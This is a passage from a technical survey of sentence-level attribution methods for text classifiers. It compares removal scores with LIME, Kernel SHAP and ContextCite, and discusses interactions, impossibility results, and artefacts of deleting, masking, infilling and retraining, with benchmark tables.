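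Their remedy is to find the copies automatically and cover them together. A model writes down the fact in the passage, searches for other passages that might contain it, and checks whether each one states the same fact with the same value. This missed nearly half of the pages with copies, but it closed 78% of the gap between covering one passage and covering every known copy. Covering every block of text with a matching number or phrase removed the fact at least as thoroughly, but hid three times the area and changed more of the answers that should have stayed the same.

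A developer could adapt this to removal scores by grouping sentences that state the same fact and deleting each group together. The grouping adds few classifier runs, but it depends on another model correctly identifying which sentences state the same fact.

### Where single deletions fail on the Jevidence benchmark

Cheng and colleagues' trained probe beats removal scores mainly on questions where no single marked sentence matters much. Their full analysis divides the questions into four groups, assigning each question to the first group whose condition it meets.

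| Group | Condition |
|---|---|
| One sentence matters | Deleting some marked sentence lowers the probability by at least 0.05 |
| Only all together matter | No single marked sentence does this, but deleting all of them (at least two) does |
| Unmarked text also carries the evidence | Deleting all marked sentences changes the probability by less than 0.05; they alone preserve the answer with at least half its probability; deleting the document changes the answer |
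| Document not needed | All other questions |

The probe leads by at least 20 points in each of the last three groups, which fits the two-sentence example. But the groups don't correspond exactly to repetition and interaction. Three marked sentences whose removal lowers the probability by an independent 0.02 each fall in the group where only all together matter, although they repeat nothing. Sentences that work only together get high removal scores, so they are counted among the questions where one sentence matters. The split therefore doesn't show how common they are.

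The "document not needed" group holds the questions left over from the other groups, so the model may still need the document for some of them. For example, a model may base its answer on an unmarked sentence, so that deleting the marked sentences doesn't change the answer but keeping only them does. The question then ends up in this group even though the model needs the document, and a low score for the marked sentences would be accurate.

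### Deleting many sentences at once

Several methods estimate the importance of each sentence from texts with many sentences missing. They fit a surrogate, a simple model that imitates the classifier on variants of a single input. Cheng and colleagues ran three of them, which share the same outline:

1. Draw a random list $z$ of ones and zeros, one per sentence, and delete every sentence with a zero.
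2. Run the classifier on the shortened text and record the log-odds $y$ of its original label.
3. Repeat with new random lists, then fit a linear formula $g(z) = \beta_0 + \sum_i \beta_i z_i$ that predicts $y$ from the sentences present.
4. Rank the sentences by their coefficients $\beta_i$.

The median document has 36 sentences, so the formula has 37 unknown numbers. With only 32 shortened texts, many different formulas would fit them perfectly. The three methods differ mainly in how they choose and weight the texts and how they select one formula.

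**LIME**, which Marco Tulio Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin introduced in *"Why Should I Trust You?"* (2016), gives more weight to texts that resemble the original when fitting its formula. In this test, it used the full text and 32 shortened versions. For each version, it picked how many sentences to delete, with every number equally likely, and then which ones. A version that kept half of its sentences counted about half as much as the full text, and one that kept a quarter counted about 14% as much. Many formulas can fit these texts, so LIME selects one by penalizing the squared coefficients, which keeps them small.

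**Kernel SHAP**, from Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee's *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), chooses its weights so that the coefficients approximate Shapley values. A text with $|z|$ of the $m$ sentences left gets the weight

$$\pi(z) = \frac{m-1}{\binom{m}{|z|}\,|z|\,(m-|z|)}.$$

This favours texts that are nearly complete or nearly empty, where the effect of a single sentence is easiest to isolate. The method also forces the coefficients to add up to the difference in log-odds between the full document and an empty one. Cheng and colleagues again used 32 shortened texts and kept the software's default limit of ten sentences with a nonzero score. In a 36-sentence document, at least 26 sentences therefore tie at zero.

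**ContextCite** comes from Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, who built it to trace the statements that language models write back to their sources. It keeps each sentence with a probability of one half, independently of the others, and weights all texts equally. With 128 texts, the fit is

$$\min_{\beta_0,\,\beta}\; \frac{1}{128}\sum_{j=1}^{128}\Big(y_j - \beta_0 - \sum_i \beta_i z_i^{(j)}\Big)^2 + \lambda \sum_i |\beta_i|.$$

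The LASSO penalty on the right sets many coefficients to exactly zero. That suits documents where only a few sentences matter, which Cohen-Wang and colleagues found to be typical. In one of their examples, 32 shortened versions of a 98-sentence text were enough to fit an accurate surrogate. Two sentences accounted for most of the response, and deleting both changed the log-odds by nearly the sum of the changes from deleting each alone.

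### Results on the same questions

The table gives Hit@1 in percent, with removal scores for comparison.

| Model | Removal scores | ContextCite, 128 runs | LIME, 32 runs | Kernel SHAP, 32 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B, prompted | 62.9 | 79.2 | 66.2 | 54.4 |
| Gemma 4 31B, fine-tuned | 78.4 | 86.4 | 78.9 | 62.6 |
| Gemma 4 12B, prompted | 63.9 | 74.6 | 64.1 | 46.4 |
| Gemma 4 12B, fine-tuned | 75.0 | 82.8 | 74.1 | 59.1 |
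| Qwen3.6 27B, prompted | 73.2 | 81.2 | 71.6 | 54.0 |
| Qwen3.6 27B, fine-tuned | 80.4 | 87.1 | 79.4 | 62.2 |
| Qwen3.5 4B, prompted | 66.3 | 71.7 | 62.9 | 41.5 |
| Qwen3.5 4B, fine-tuned | 77.1 | 81.9 | 73.2 | 57.3 |

ContextCite is the best of the four on every model, with a lead of 4.8 to 16.3 points over removal scores. LIME roughly ties with removal scores, and Kernel SHAP is far behind. (The trained probe beats ContextCite on six of the eight models.)

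ContextCite improves on removal scores most where repetition seems most likely. On Evidence Inference, whose trial reports often give the main result more than once, it leads by 23 points on average, and it raises Hit@1 from 38.5% to 81.0% for the prompted Gemma 4 31B. On MultiRC, where every question needs at least two sentences, its average lead is under two points. The lead is small there, as the two-sentence example would lead us to expect, because single deletions work well on sentences that are needed together.

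Repetition may not be the whole explanation. On the median document, ContextCite also used more than three times as many classifier runs as removal scores. Each of its coefficients averages over many different texts, which smooths out the classifier's odd reactions to any one deletion. A fair test would compare the methods on documents with and without repeated evidence, using the same number of runs for each method.

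Kernel SHAP's poor results come at least partly from the small number of runs and the limit of ten sentences. On SciFact, where the median abstract has nine sentences, it beats removal scores on all eight models, by up to 8.4 points. On HotpotQA, where the median document has 48 sentences, it trails them by 27 to 39 points. The benchmark is therefore weak evidence of how well accurate Shapley values would do on long documents.

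### Cost and sampling noise

ContextCite needs 129 runs per question, compared with 37 for removal scores on the median document. It takes a little over twice as long, probably because its shortened texts contain about half of the document. Removal scores need more runs as documents grow, while ContextCite can keep the same number of random texts. The classifier processes about the same amount of text under both methods at 64 sentences, and less under ContextCite for longer documents.

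*AttriBoT* (2024) reduces the computation needed for leave-one-out scores in other ways, such as using a smaller model to discard unpromising passages first, with some loss of accuracy. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) points out that surrogates also require extra computation, because each new input needs its own surrogate, fitted from scratch on shortened versions of that input.

Random deletion also adds noise. With 128 texts, a sentence's coefficient is roughly the average log-odds of the 64 texts that contain it minus the average of the 64 that don't. If the other deletions make the log-odds vary with a standard deviation of 2, this difference has a standard error of about 0.35, and halving that error takes four times as many runs. Sentences with small effects will change rank when someone repeats the calculation with new random texts. Yuan and colleagues found ContextCite's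 rankings only moderately stable between 64 and 128 runs. Removal scores involve no random choice, so the same classifier should give the same ranking every time.

In their own tests, Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that ContextCite matched or beat leave-one-out scores with as few as 32 runs. One of their measures was how well the scores predict the effect of deleting a random half of the sentences, which favours ContextCite because it fits its scores to deletions of that kind. If a user wants to know the effect of deleting one sentence, the leave-one-out score measures it directly, while a surrogate can only estimate it.

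### What a linear surrogate misses

A linear formula gives each sentence one fixed effect, whatever else the text contains. Fitted to all four versions of the museum text with equal weight and no penalty, it gives each sentence a coefficient of 0.2 on the probability scale, both when the sentences repeat each other and when they work only together. Only the formula's errors distinguish the two cases. Under repetition, it predicts 0.6, 0.8, 0.8 and 1.0 for the text with neither sentence, only A, only B and both, where the true values are 0.5, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.9. Every prediction is off by 0.1, which a developer can't see from the coefficients alone.

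The method underrates sentences in larger groups. Suppose $n$ sentences repeat one fact that is worth 0.4, and the method keeps each with a probability of one half. Each sentence matters only in texts where all the others are missing, so its expected coefficient is $0.4/2^{n-1}$. For five copies that is 0.025, compared with a Shapley value of 0.08. The result is the same if five sentences work only together, because each matters only when the other four are present. All five survive in about four of the 128 texts, so the method has few examples of their combined effect. A removal score would give each of the five sentences that work only together the full 0.4.

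Yuan and colleagues observed the dilution when they applied ContextCite to passages of text. When the input contained a copy of the marked passage, that passage received about a third of the score it would otherwise get, and its average rank dropped from 2.7 to 13.0. All the copies together received about the same score as a single passage that had no copy.

Surrogates can include interactions by adding terms for groups of sentences. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "Her acting never fails to impress". Scoring each word separately makes "never" and "fails" both look positive, when only the double negative is positive. Considering every possible group quickly requires too much computation as the number of units grows, and *ProxySPEX* (2025) puts the limit of an earlier general framework at about 20 units. SPEX relies on the observation that only a few groups usually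 matter, and it chooses its deletions so that a decoding algorithm from error-correcting codes can identify those groups.

On long inputs, Kang and colleagues reconstructed a model's outputs up to 20% better than with single scores. In HotpotQA, one of their three datasets, the units were sentences, and the groups they found also agreed with the human-marked evidence. But their settings imply roughly 20,000 model runs for a 64-sentence document, which is hard to justify for a classifier used mainly for its speed.

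### Formal limits on one score per sentence

More runs can reduce the noise, but they can't make one number per sentence describe an interaction. In the two-sentence example, there are three possible deletions: A, B, or both. Suppose the sentences work only together, so that each of these deletions lowers the probability by 0.4. If A and B have scores $a$ and $b$, and the score for deleting both is $a + b$, the total error is

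$$|0.4 - a| + |0.4 - b| + |0.4 - a - b| \ge 0.4$$

for any choice of $a$ and $b$. Removal scores reach this minimum by being right about the single deletions and wrong by 0.4 about the joint one. Shapley values also reach it, by being right about the joint deletion and wrong by 0.2 about each of the others. Under repetition, the minimum is again 0.4, and both methods reach it in the same way. The choice between them is thus a choice of which deletions to describe correctly.

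*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) extends this kind of bound to any number of features that matter only when all are present. It conjectures, without proof, that the smallest possible total error grows exponentially with the number of features. However, this total adds up the errors over all possible deletions, whose number doubles with each added feature, so the average error could shrink even if the total grows exponentially.

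In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove a broader result about methods that are "complete" and "linear", such as SHAP. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and a baseline, such as the model's average output on other inputs. It is linear if, whenever the model adds up separate functions of each feature, every feature gets the score it would get alone. They show that, for sufficiently flexible models, no test based on such scores can reliably determine how the output responds to small changes in a feature. The test's specificity is at most one minus its sensitivity, which is no better than guessing.

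The proof constructs two models that behave differently near the input but receive the same score, because their behaviour elsewhere offsets the difference. In experiments with trained neural networks, SHAP's accuracy at predicting whether raising a feature would raise the output was also close to that of random guessing.

The theorem doesn't directly cover sentence deletion because it assumes features that vary continuously. The argument extends to features with many separate values, but a sentence is only present or absent. Still, the museum example shows the same problem on a small scale. The Shapley values are 0.2 and 0.2 in both cases, but deleting A leaves the score unchanged in one and lowers it by 0.4 in the other, so no rule based on those values can predict the effect of the deletion.

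Removal scores are not complete, as their sums of 0 and 0.8 show, so the theorem doesn't apply to them. They are closer to what Bilodeau and colleagues recommend, which is to decide exactly what one wants to know about the model and then run it on the inputs needed to find out. Measuring the effect of one sentence means deleting that sentence, and measuring the effect of a fact means deleting every sentence that states it.

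## Is the model's output on a shortened text a fair comparison?

Every removal score compares the classifier's output on a real document with its output on an artificially shortened version. If the probability falls, the cause may be the lost information or the gap left in the text, and the score doesn't separate the two. The shortened text may also be out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the model's training data, and training does little to ensure sensible outputs on such inputs.

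### What deleting a sentence disturbs

Suppose a classifier judges whether a document supports the claim "The trial had approval before recruitment began", and the document reads "Dr Moreau chaired the committee. She approved the trial in May. Recruitment began in June." A reader could confirm the claim without the first sentence, which only introduces a name. But deleting that sentence leaves it unclear who "she" is. If the probability of "supported" then falls from 0.92 to 0.80 (invented figures), the first sentence gets a removal score of 0.12, although all the evidence is in the other two.

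A developer could find out why the probability fell by deleting the first sentence and also changing "She" to "Dr Moreau". If the probability rises to 0.91, the broken reference accounts for 0.11 of the score, and the missing fact that she chaired the committee accounts for 0.01.

Sometimes, though, a broken reference is a real loss of information. If the claim were "Dr Moreau approved the trial", only the first two sentences together would support it, so the drop would reflect lost evidence. Whether a drop is an artefact therefore depends on the claim as well as the text.

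Deletion can also change what the remaining sentences mean. In "Reviewers praised the plan. The deputy called the dose too high. The chair disagreed", the chair is defending the plan against the deputy. Without the middle sentence, the chair seems to disagree with the reviewers and oppose the plan. For the claim "The chair supported the plan", the deputy's objection could easily get the highest removal score, and a user would then see a criticism of the plan presented as evidence that the chair supported it.

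Removing a sentence can also change the model's output for reasons unrelated to the sentence's meaning. In *Sentence-Level Context Sensitivity as a Training-Free Detector of Unsupported Content*, Bouke (2026) removes passages from a source to see which sentences of an answer depend on them. He warns that part of the measured change may come from side effects of the removal, which shortens the source, moves later tokens to new positions and can break the formatting. He doesn't measure how large that part is. Tables are an obvious risk, since Cheng and colleagues treat each row as a separate unit, and deleting a header row leaves columns of numbers without labels.

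Some of the error from shortening the text cancels out when the scores are used only for ranking. If a classifier's confidence drops by about 0.02 whenever a document gets shorter, every sentence's score rises by that amount and the order stays the same, though a fixed threshold would still select too many sentences. A dangling pronoun is worse for the ranking because it raises only the score of the sentence whose removal left it dangling.

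### Models can overreact or fail to react

Kim, Yi and colleagues (2020) argue in *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization* that neural networks tend to be less confident on unfamiliar inputs, so erasing an unimportant word makes it look important. In their example, a classifier gives "It's also, clearly, great fun" a 0.979 probability of being positive. Replacing the second comma with a padding symbol lowers this to 0.890, which makes the comma look as if it contributed to the positive sentiment.

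The error can also depend on the label. Harbecke and Alt (2020), in *Considering Likelihood in NLP Classification Explanations with Occlusion and Language Modeling*, imagine a sentiment classifier that labels all ungrammatical text negative. Deleting "masterpiece" from "It's a masterpiece." leaves "It's a .", which this classifier labels negative because it is ungrammatical. Many words in a positive review would then seem important regardless of their meaning, while deleting words from a negative review would change little.

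An older experiment found models that reacted too little to deleted words. Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, repeatedly deleted the least important word of an input as long as the model's answer stayed the same. One model had to answer the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" from a paragraph about Nikola Tesla. When only the word "did" was left of the question, the model still gave the correct answer, and its confidence had risen from 0.78 to 0.91.

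They repeated this on three tasks and could often reduce the question or statement to one or two words. People did much worse with the reduced versions than with the originals, scoring 31.7 instead of 80.6 on questions about a paragraph and 40.6 instead of 76.1 on questions about an image. When people were asked to choose between a reduced input and one with words deleted at random, they split almost evenly on most tasks.

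Deleting one word sometimes made a question unanswerable. When "Broncos" was deleted from "Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl?", a reader could not tell which of the two teams in the paragraph the question was about, but the model's confidence stayed the same. The removal score of "Broncos" would be about zero. Feng and colleagues don't blame the method for this, since the score correctly shows that the model was ignoring a word needed to answer the question. They are more worried about problems that appear only after several deletions, which scores for single deletions can't reveal.

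These models predate BERT, and Feng and colleagues shortened the question while leaving the paragraph whole, the reverse of what removal scores usually do. Their results are therefore more useful as a warning about confidence than as an estimate of how current classifiers behave. As a remedy, they trained the models further to spread their probability evenly over the possible answers when given a reduced input. After this training, questions about a paragraph could be shortened to an average of only 5.0 words, compared with 2.3 before, with no loss of accuracy on complete questions.

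### Do whole sentences suffer less than single words?

There are good reasons to think the comparison is fair. Deleting a sentence leaves the others grammatical, while deleting a word usually breaks the sentence it was in. Documents also vary in length and often skip steps, so a report with one sentence missing may look much like any other report. But a sentence is a larger piece of text than a word, and only deleting whole sentences produces misunderstandings like the one about the chair.

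Most of the evidence concerns words rather than sentences. *Double Trouble* (Pham, Bui and colleagues, 2021) measured how many percentage points of accuracy BERT classifiers lost on altered texts.

| Change to the text | Film reviews | Sentence pairs (e-SNLI) | MultiRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| One word deleted | 3.5 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| One word replaced by a language model | 2.2 | 4.9 | 0.2 |
| About half of the words deleted | 16.4 | 25.7 | 17.9 |

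The MultiRC texts average about 300 tokens and the others 20 to 24, so the same deletion removes a much smaller share of a MultiRC text. The accuracy losses also include cases where the missing word mattered, so the average loss from odd text alone must be smaller still. However, accuracy changes only when the predicted label does. A classifier could lose ten points of confidence after every deletion without making any new errors, and all its removal scores would be wrong by 0.10.

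The share of the text that is missing seems to matter most. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, report that the distortion grows strongly with this share. They measure it by comparing how often a model chooses each label on full and on partly erased inputs. If $c_y$ is the share of full inputs that get label $y$ and $c'_y$ is the share of erased ones, the bias is

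$$\sum_y c'_y \log \frac{c'_y}{c_y}.$$

It is zero if a classifier answers "supported" for the same share of full and partly erased documents, and about 0.046 if it does so for 50% of full documents and 35% of partly erased ones.

This measure assumes that random erasure should leave the balance of labels unchanged. That is reasonable for one of the paper's examples, a brain scan in which the tumour is still visible. It is less reasonable for checking a claim against a document, because a good classifier should switch to "not mentioned" more often as evidence disappears.

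Removing one sentence cuts about 3% of the text from a 36-sentence document and about 11% from a nine-sentence abstract. ContextCite, the surrogate method, deletes a random half of the sentences, yet it matched human-marked evidence better than removal scores did, so unfamiliar input evidently didn't ruin its rankings. None of this directly shows how much of a typical sentence's removal score is an artefact. Measuring that would require pairs of deletions like the one with "She" and "Dr Moreau", across many documents.

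Sridhar and colleagues also propose a correction that doesn't require retraining the classifier. It multiplies the logits by a matrix and adds a constant to each, with values chosen so that the corrected output on an erased input matches the original prediction on the full one. This reduced the bias on medical images, tables and exam questions, the last with an eight-billion-parameter language model. The correction would be of limited help for removal scores. With two labels, a correction that stretches and shifts the log-odds does so in the same way for every deletion from a document, so it normally leaves the ranking of the sentences unchanged. It could also hide real effects, because its target is always the original label, even when the decisive evidence has been removed.

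### Other ways to take a sentence out

Deletion is only one removal operator. The table shows what several operators would do to the first sentence of the museum document, "Visitors under 16 do not pay for entry", and what a developer could learn from each.

| Operator | What takes the sentence's place | What the developer learns |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Nothing, and the text closes up | What the model returns if the document never contained the sentence |
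| Masking | A row of mask symbols | What it returns if a sentence is there but unreadable |
| Infilling | A likely sentence, such as "Visitors under 12 do not pay" | What it returns if the document had said something else that fits |
| Text from other documents | "The castle opens at nine" | What it returns if the space contains unrelated text |

Deletion is the natural way to test whether a decision would stay the same without a sentence. Masking keeps the length and positions the same, but it helps only if the model has learned what a mask means. BERT's initial training includes masks, though the model may forget them while learning a particular task. Language models of the kind behind most decision models usually learn by predicting the next word, without any masks. In a small test on GPT-2, an early model of this kind, Basu and Chakraborty got such poor results from masking that they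 used other operators for language models.

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, compared five operators for removing words, using the same random selections of words for each. They trained ten BERT and ten RoBERTa classifiers on each of two datasets, removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the words, and measured the loss of accuracy. Accuracy fell least when they replaced the words with mask symbols or blocked the model's attention to them. For RoBERTa on film reviews, plain deletion lost up to 4.7 points more than blocking attention. Infilling regularly lost over ten points more than the best operator.

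Hase and colleagues interpret a smaller drop in accuracy as a sign that the altered text is less strange to the model. This interpretation works fairly well for the operators that insert nothing. But infilled text can contain new evidence for the wrong label, and a classifier that relies on that evidence loses accuracy even though the text looks normal.

### Filling the gap with likely text

Deletion shows how a model reacts if a word is absent. Kim and colleagues instead ask how it would react if other words stood in the same place. They have BERT propose replacements and average the classifier's output over them. For a sentence $s_i$, the average would be

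$$\tilde{p}(\hat{y} \mid x \setminus s_i) = \sum_{s} q(s \mid x \setminus s_i)\, p(\hat{y} \mid x_{i \to s}),$$

where $q$ is the language model's probability for replacement $s$, and $x_{i \to s}$ is the document with $s$ in place of $s_i$. Suppose a language model proposes three sentences for the gap in the museum document.

| Replacement | Its probability | Probability of "supported" |
|---|---|---|
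| Visitors under 12 do not pay for entry. | 0.5 | 0.90 |
| Tickets cost 12 euros. | 0.3 | 0.40 |
| The museum closes on Mondays. | 0.2 | 0.60 |

The average is 0.69, so the original sentence scores 0.90 − 0.69 = 0.21, compared with 0.30 under deletion. The score is lower because half the time the replacement also says that some children enter free. The sentence about ticket prices has the opposite effect because it adds evidence against the claim.

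Kim and colleagues worked with single words, for which BERT can list every candidate, and ignored any candidate with a probability below one in 100,000. Neutral words in film reviews scored 0.053 on average with infilling and 0.175 when a padding symbol replaced them. Nobody could list every candidate for a whole sentence, so a developer would have to sample a few replacements and run the classifier on each. With ten samples per sentence, a 36-sentence document would need 361 runs instead of the 37 needed for deletion.

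Harbecke and Alt independently developed almost the same method and found that its scores often differ from those of deletion. Deleting "forced" from "forced, familiar and thoroughly condescending" barely affects a classifier that correctly calls the text negative. Replacing it with "beautiful" or "warm" makes the classifier call the text positive, so the word scores highly with infilling. The average correlation between the two kinds of score was 0.60 for judging whether one sentence follows from another, 0.52 for film reviews, and only 0.25 for judging whether a sentence is grammatical. The last result makes sense because deleting a word can itself make a sentence ungrammatical. A low correlation shows that the choice between deletion and infilling matters, but not which is better.

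Pham and colleagues put infilling through harder tests and found no evidence that it beats plain deletion for single words. Kim and colleagues had earlier reported success with infilling, but their result depended on a test that also used it: they replaced the top-scoring words with BERT's suggestions and measured how quickly the classifier's confidence fell. When Pham and colleagues deleted the words instead, deletion ranked first of four methods and infilling last. Explanation methods tend to score better on tests that remove text the same way they do.

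They also found a flaw in the idea itself. If BERT predicts a missing word with certainty, the only replacement is the original word, so the classifier's average probability equals its original probability and the word scores zero. For example, BERT gives "hot" a probability of 0.9997 in "prepare hot air balloons for takeoff". The word scores near zero even after the classifier's last layer has been filled with random numbers, so the score carries no information about the classifier. BERT guessed the missing word correctly in about half to two-thirds of cases, depending on the dataset.

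Language models rarely reproduce a sentence word for word, but they can reproduce its content. If the museum document states elsewhere that children enter free, a good language model may well fill the gap with another sentence saying so. Infilling therefore has the same problem with repeated facts as deletion, and can make it worse, because the language model may restore a fact that the rest of the document only implies.

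Infilling did help a little when many words were missing. Pham and colleagues used BERT to fill the gaps in the half-deleted texts that LIME relies on. The resulting explanations did slightly but consistently better in tests that retrain the classifier, but agreed slightly less with the words people had marked. The improvement fits the earlier pattern, since infilling has more to restore when half the words are missing than when only one is.

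### How often the operator changes the verdict

In *ICE*, Basu and Chakraborty measured how far conclusions about faithfulness depend on the operator. They tested seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on sentiment in short and long film reviews, e-SNLI sentence pairs, and news topics.

1. Score every token by the model's attention or by its gradients, which estimate how sensitive the output is to each token.
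2. Keep the top 20% of tokens and either delete the rest or replace them with tokens drawn from other examples, avoiding words that give away a label.
3. Measure how much of the original prediction survives, on a scale where 0 is the result for an empty input and 1 is the result for the full text.
4. Repeat with 50 random selections of the same size and record the share that the explanation beats, called its win rate.

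In their example, a model gives "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" a score of 0.78 for positive sentiment, compared with 0.50 for an empty input. If only "gorgeous" and "seductive" are kept, the score is 0.72, so (0.72 − 0.50) / (0.78 − 0.50) = 79% of the increase over the empty input remains. If random words fill the gaps, giving "gorgeous a seductive an", the score is 0.61 and only 39% of the increase remains. The win rate falls from 92% to 68%.

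The random selections are the best part of the design. They remove as much text as the explanation does, so a general loss of confidence on shortened text affects both sides of the comparison. Without them, almost any selection can look important because deleting text degrades the output.

Chance would give a win rate of 50%, and Basu and Chakraborty count anything above 55% as positive evidence of faithfulness. Changing the operator moved the result across the 55% threshold in 5 of the 28 model-task combinations for which they compared attention scores. The table gives the win rates, in percent, for three of these combinations.

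| Model and task | Deletion | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, sentence pairs | 86.4 | 42.6 |
| Qwen 2.5, sentence pairs | 77.3 | 77.5 |
| Llama 3.2, long film reviews | 71.3 | 91.8 |

For Llama on sentence pairs, the same explanations appear either highly faithful or worse than random, depending on whether words are deleted or replaced. Such large differences are unusual, and the median gap between deletion and replacement on short texts was only 1.7 points. Deletion usually gave the higher win rate on short texts, but replacement did for most models on long reviews, probably because deleting 80% of the words badly damages a long review.

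These results don't apply directly to removal scores, because the explanations came from attention and gradients, the units were tokens, and each test removed 80% of the text. Replacement also isn't a neutral standard for judging deletion, since it can produce text like "gorgeous a seductive an", which isn't normal English. The advice to use at least two operators and treat disagreement between them as uncertainty about the explanation still applies.

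### Retraining after removal

Another approach is to train a model on the shortened texts, so that they resemble its training data. Sara Hooker and colleagues proposed the best-known version, remove-and-retrain (ROAR), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018). They score the parts of every input in the training and test sets, remove the highest-scoring parts, train a new model on what is left, and measure its accuracy. They repeat the training five times for each setting to average out chance. Because the new model was trained on inputs with gaps, a fall in accuracy should mean that useful information has been lost.

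Pham and colleagues applied this test to word-level removal scores on short film reviews. Classifiers trained and tested on complete reviews were right 92.6% of the time. New classifiers were right only 74.6% of the time when the top-scoring 10% of words were removed, compared with 89.2% when a random 10% were removed. The high-scoring words clearly matter for judging sentiment. Because the classifiers were new, the larger drop can't come from an old model handling missing words badly.

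The test is less reliable when a text repeats a fact, because accuracy may not fall until every copy is gone. In *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* (2021), Madsen, Meade and colleagues therefore remove a few words, retrain, compute new scores with the new model, and repeat. Across eight datasets and two kinds of model, they found that an importance measure's faithfulness depends on both the model and the task. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports that the scores from retraining can themselves have a persistent bias, related to how blurry an importance map is.

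The gaps can also reveal the correct label. If the scores are calculated for that label, the removal strips praise from positive reviews and complaints from negative ones. A new model could learn that a review with its praise missing is positive, so its accuracy would stay high even though the removed words were important.

The main objection is that the retrained model is not the one whose decisions need explaining. Suppose the deposit classifier relies on the name of the court. If that name were removed from every training text, a new classifier could learn to use the missed deadline instead and be just as accurate. The court's name would then appear unimportant because the task can be done without it, even though the original classifier relies on it. Retraining can show whether a method tends to find useful information across a dataset, but it can't show whether the explanation of a single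 decision is faithful.

### Training the model to accept gaps

Hase and colleagues agree that explaining a different model is a problem, and they also use this point against the usual objection to deletion. Critics had said that nobody can tell whether confidence falls because information is missing or because the input is strange. Hase and colleagues reply that there is no such ambiguity for a given trained model, because changing the input changed the output. Asking what the model would have returned if the shortened text had been familiar means asking about a different model, trained on different data.

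Their own objection is that people expect an explanation to show what a model has learned to treat as evidence, but on inputs unlike any in its training, a model's output depends partly on accidents such as its random initial weights. For example, if a BERT classifier is trained to judge the sentiment of single words, masking the word leaves only a mask symbol, which never occurred in the classifier's training data. Every importance score is then the difference between the output for a word and the output for that symbol. A score can measure this difference accurately and still mislead readers about what the model has learned.

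This matters most to someone who wants to know what a model learned. A user who only wants to know whether this classifier's output would have been different without a sentence can delete the sentence and see, even if the output changes for accidental reasons.

Hase and colleagues' solution is to train the model on incomplete texts as well. They add a second copy of each training text with words randomly removed, keeping the original label and between 5% and 50% of the words. This lowered accuracy on complete texts by an average of 0.7 points over six datasets. Accuracy on texts with missing words improved by up to 22.9 points, and the choice of operator made almost no difference.

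Shortened texts can keep their original labels in training even when the decisive words are gone. The same remaining words will sometimes occur with one label and sometimes with another, so the model does best by returning the probability of each label given what is left. A removal score from this model has a clear meaning, which is how much less likely the label is without the sentence. Feng and colleagues instead train the model to be as uncertain as possible on reduced inputs, even when the remaining words hint at the label. Models trained in these two ways could agree on every complete document and still produce different removal scores.

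The training also changed which explanations looked good. Hase and colleagues built several search methods that try many selections of words and keep the best one. The goal is either to preserve the prediction with the selected words alone (sufficiency) or to lower its probability as far as possible by removing them (comprehensiveness). The most successful method, parallel local search, starts from ten random selections, makes small changes to each, and accepts a change only if it improves the result. When limited to about 1,000 model runs, it was the only method that consistently beat picking the best of many random selections.

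On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about Wikipedia passages, removing the words this search found lowered an ordinary model's confidence by 72.8 points, compared with 52.0 for LIME's words. In models trained on texts with gaps, the drops were 47.8 and 36.3 points. Hase and colleagues conclude that confidence is easier to push to an extreme when the inputs are unfamiliar. So a search on an ordinary model partly finds texts that the model handles badly, much as Feng and colleagues' deletions produced nonsense.

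Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, extended the training to every degree of masking by leaving half of each batch complete and masking anywhere from none to all of the words in the other half. RoBERTa models trained this way lost no accuracy on complete texts across 16 datasets. On fully masked texts, ordinary models did worse than always guessing the most common label, while the new ones matched that guess. In a statistical test of the models' internal states, partly masked texts consistently passed as familiar input only with the new models.

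With these models, they masked the highest-scoring words step by step, recomputing the scores each time, and compared the loss of accuracy with that from masking random words. On film reviews, the average advantage over random masking was 51.6 points for word-level removal scores, 31.8 for integrated gradients, and 56.4 for a search that directly optimises this test. When the removal scores ignored the sign of the change, their advantage fell to 16.6 points, because masking a mix of words that support a label and words that count against it does less to change the prediction.

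These results show that removal scores can work very well on a model trained to handle gaps in the text. They don't show how much that training improved the scores, because Madsen and colleagues considered their test invalid on ordinary models and didn't run it on them.

If a developer trains a second classifier on texts with gaps only to explain the first, the explanations describe the wrong model. A team that fine-tunes its own decision model could avoid this by adding documents with missing sentences to the training data of the model it puts into use. Some of those documents should have only a small gap, because removal scores delete one sentence at a time. Hase and colleagues' training did not include such small gaps. Madsen and colleagues leave models that predict the next word to future work, but suggest telling such models in the prompt that some content may be redacted.

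Users of a closed model such as Jev can't retrain it, but they can repeat the most important comparisons using something other than deletion. For instance, they can replace each of the three top-scoring sentences with an unrelated one of similar length, which takes three more runs. If a sentence's score is high after deletion but near zero after replacement, its rank may come from the gap left by the deletion rather than from its content.

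## How can faithfulness be tested without human evidence?

Human annotations show what people accept as evidence, so a test of faithfulness needs another standard. Most tests change the text and check whether the model's output changes as the explanation implies. Some researchers instead train a model whose reasons they know in advance, or ask people to predict a model's decisions from the explanations.

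### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

DeYoung and colleagues built two measures of this kind into ERASER. If $E$ is the set of selected sentences,

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = p(\hat{y} \mid x) - p(\hat{y} \mid x \setminus E), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = p(\hat{y} \mid x) - p(\hat{y} \mid E).$$

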